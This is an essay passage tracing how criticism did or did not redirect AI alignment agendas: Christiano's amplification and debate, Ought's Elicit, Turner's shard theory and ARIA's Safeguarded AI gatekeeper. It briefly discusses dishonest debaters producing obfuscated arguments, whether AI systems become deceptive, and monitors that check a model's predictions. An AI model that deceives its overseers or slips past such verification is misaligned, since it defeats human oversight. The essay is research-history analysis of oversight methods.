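Criticism of the whole scheme had much less visible effect. Christiano said the prize helped clarify his thinking and showed him where he needed to explain his research better. But in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, held in August 2019, well over a year after Yudkowsky's critique and the prize, he was still relatively optimistic about iterated amplification. He knew that MIRI's researchers thought his approach was hiding the core difficulties of alignment, but he was not yet convinced that there was a deep core difficulty.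 He said he might change his mind after seeing whether AI systems became deceptive, how they responded to simple oversight, and how much progress alignment researchers made. He also expected to learn something about which parts of the problem were hard if he tried the obvious approach and it failed.

This is roughly what happened with debate. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate and amplification could verify anything a model knew, as long as there was an argument for it with steps people could understand, even if it was far too long to write out. After their experiments, they called this hope "overly optimistic". They began to consider other approaches, such as "learning the prior", which looks for background assumptions that people would accept and that also explain a model's training data. They thought theory or machine learning experiments would be a better way to investigate these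 ideas than more debates between people.

Barnes and Christiano also acknowledged that Irving and others had raised the general problem several years earlier. Their new observation was that dishonest debaters could often create such arguments in ordinary language. Researchers had known about the objection in theory, but it changed the programme only after people kept running into it in practice.

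Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021, soon after this work, and founded ARC, where he turned to eliciting latent knowledge. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session three months later, he said he had left mainly to do more conceptual and theoretical work. He had always expected to return to that work, and would probably have gone earlier if Irving's departure hadn't left him managing the alignment team. He also had less reason to stay because many of the colleagues he talked to had left.

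Christiano did not say here that amplification had failed. But when asked what work he was proudest of, he gave two answers, and one was a series of theoretical steps that included "getting a clear picture of the limits of iterated amplification" and then starting his new project. He credited no outside critic in that answer. The 2018 critics may still have influenced him, since some of them had argued that people could not safely split up some important problems. His work with Barnes is a better explanation for his change of view, because it came between his optimism in 2019 and his description of the limits in 2021.

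Christiano started the new programme despite other people's doubts. He put the chance of finding an algorithm that should, on paper, align powerful AI systems at about 50%. He thought most people around him considered success unlikely but were excited for him to try.

Other researchers redesigned debate in response to the problem of obfuscated arguments. They stated that the later protocols were meant to address it, and no other explanation seems needed. This is the clearest case of a criticism redirecting years of work on an agenda, and the critics had worked on the agenda themselves.

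### Ought's turn to Elicit

Ought moved from experiments on factored cognition to forecasting tools, and then to Elicit, an AI research assistant. Wentworth's 2022 critique, which used Ought's relay experiment as evidence that people can't split up most problems, came too late to prompt this change. Ought had invited people in December 2020 to test a research assistant built on the language model GPT-3.

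Ought's own disappointing results came first. New capabilities probably also mattered, because GPT-3 could attempt some of the small tasks that Ought had previously given to people.

Ought did not present Elicit as a retreat from factored cognition, which splits a question into smaller ones. To find out whether a study was double-blind, for example, the system could check whether the participants knew which group they were in, whether the researchers knew, and which paragraphs mention a placebo. A language model can answer each of these smaller questions from a short piece of text. Ought hoped to extend the method to journalism and policy work.

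Amplification needed people to be able to split up problems whose answers they cannot check, and a useful product does not show whether they can. When asked whether anyone was still researching factored cognition apart from its use in Elicit, Ought's chief operating officer, who posts as jungofthewon, was not sure. Wentworth had implied that some new researchers were interested. Ought had therefore stopped focusing on the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky before anyone had resolved it.

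### Turner's move away from shard theory

Turner says he stopped writing about shard theory because he got stuck and burned out before he could get past the basics, although he had more to say. Some readers told him that everyone already knew these ideas, or that they had invented them long ago, and he felt gaslit because they didn't seem to understand the theory. He also thought he was failing to communicate many of his intuitions.

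Turner's other reason was scientific. He had not yet confirmed that real systems develop several shards that are active in different situations, so further theory seemed less important. He turned to experiments, and later found some of the evidence he wanted in the maze network. Chan's review had pointed to similar gaps and suggested studying such networks, so it may have had some influence, but Turner did not give Chan's arguments as his reason.

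By Turner's account, dismissive readers helped to change the programme, though not by showing that it was wrong. "Everyone already knew this" is a fair response to the mild versions of Chan's nine theses but a poor one to the strong versions. Turner later saw signs that more people had appreciated his posts than he had realised. If he had known, he might have written more of the theory, but he would still have lacked the experimental evidence.

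### Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million British programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple (davidad), whose list of problems appears in the shallow review, designed it to show that powerful AI could work through a "gatekeeper". The gatekeeper would use a mathematical model of the world to predict the effects of an AI system's proposed actions, and would let the system act only if it could verify that those effects met a safety specification.

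Nora Ammann, who helped run the programme, answered its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The two most substantial critiques she knew of were an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson argued that any proof would apply to a simplified model, not to the world itself. For example, engineers had verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander but had not proved that the spacecraft would land safely. He also thought guarantees about the physical world would hold for short periods at best.

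Ammann replied that a model can be reliable without being exact. If a model correctly predicts that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, an operator may not need to know the precise temperature. A monitor could also compare the model's predictions with what happens, and switch to a cautious backup system if they differ. She expected advances in AI to make modelling much more complicated systems faster and easier. She said that none of the critiques undermined the case for serious investment in the approach, though she did not claim it would definitely succeed.

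The programme then changed course. ARIA (2025) had invited applications, by 1 October, for a single £18 million grant to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper would need, but it cancelled the competition without choosing a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that leading AI models had repeatedly been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the grant was meant to produce would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. When he told ARIA's chief technology officer this, the officer suggested stopping the competition immediately.

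In 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned round of funding for applications in physical systems and turned towards cybersecurity. According to the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, by then the programme's director, added in its revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely, so she wanted to concentrate on making society more resilient. By then the £18 million had gone towards tools for mathematical modelling and proof. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

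Dalrymple and Ammann attributed the new emphasis on software to rapid AI progress. Ammann had relied on future progress to answer the critics, and it came so quickly that Dalrymple no longer saw much value in part of the programme. It also weakened one of the objections Ammann had listed, that AI would not help soon enough. The new emphasis looks like a concession to Dickson, who had mainly doubted that anyone could verify physical systems. But neither Dalrymple nor Ammann gave this as a reason, their explanation fits the timing better, and the revised thesis still covers power grids and clinical trials.

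### The cases compared

The table also includes three programmes from earlier sections. Google DeepMind's interpretability team attributed its change of direction to its critics as well as its own results, while MIRI and ARC did not mention their critics when explaining theirs.

| Programme | Criticism | Change | Stated reason | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of Christiano's scheme | Dai on security amplification, Taylor on importance weights and honest predictors | Lower goals and less hope for two methods, by 2018 | The criticisms | Strong |
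| Amplification and debate as Christiano's main work | Yudkowsky, Dai and others in 2018; his own work with Barnes in 2020 | Move to ARC in 2021 | Wish to do theory, colleagues leaving; he also described finding amplification's limits | Weak for the 2018 critics, moderate for the work with Barnes |
| Debate theory | Barnes and Christiano on obfuscated arguments | New protocols from 2023 | To deal with obfuscated arguments | Strong |
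| Ought | Its own experiments; Wentworth in 2022 | Elicit, from 2020 | Large trees for ending the first experiments; Elicit as a use of factored cognition | Moderate for the experiments, none for Wentworth |
| Shard theory | Dismissive readers; Chan in 2022 | Turner turned from theory to experiments | Burnout, dismissive readers, lack of evidence | Moderate for the readers, weak for Chan |
| Interpretability at Google DeepMind | Casper, Shah and others | Pragmatic turn in 2025 | Disappointing results, with credit to earlier critics | Moderate |
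| MIRI | GiveWell in 2012, Open Philanthropy in 2016 | Ended its main newer research effort in 2020, put policy first in 2024 | Research had largely failed; too little time | Weak |
| ARC | Matolcsi in 2025 | Anomaly detection mostly set aside by 2026 | Nobody could state it as a precise conjecture | Weak |
| Safeguarded AI | Dickson, Hatfield-Dodds | Cancelled grant in 2025, turn to cybersecurity in 2026 | Faster AI progress; agreement on gatekeepers less likely | None found |

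In both cases where criticism is strongly linked to a change of direction, the critics addressed a particular mechanism that they understood in detail. Dai and Taylor gave Christiano reasons to abandon specific hopes. Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated argument precisely enough for other researchers to try to design protocols to prevent it.

Broader criticisms often led to no visible change. None of the researchers who replied to Soares's 2022 review said they were changing direction because of it. They may have been right not to change, since a researcher who doubts that the sharp left turn will happen has little reason to reorganise a programme around it. A criticism that leads to no change has failed to persuade people, but it may still be correct.

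### What public explanations leave out

Most of these cases are here because somebody explained a change in public, and people who do that are unusual. Christiano, who appears in several rows of the table, set out to answer about 80 questions in his session. Other researchers drop a project without announcing it, and nobody outside learns why. Private criticism is also nearly invisible. A colleague's comments on a draft or a funder's rejection of a proposal may prevent a bad agenda from starting, leaving no public change to explain.

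The sample is therefore good evidence that criticism sometimes changes parts of a programme, but it cannot show how often this happens. The table could overstate critics' influence, because researchers who value criticism are probably more likely to write about it. It could also understate their influence by missing most of what happens in private.

A fairer count would start with critiques rather than changes, so that it included critiques that changed nothing. Arb Research's catalogue has listed critiques of individual agendas since its first edition in 2023. For every critique in that edition, someone could ask the researchers concerned, in confidence, what they had done differently as a result. The replies would still depend on memory and honesty.
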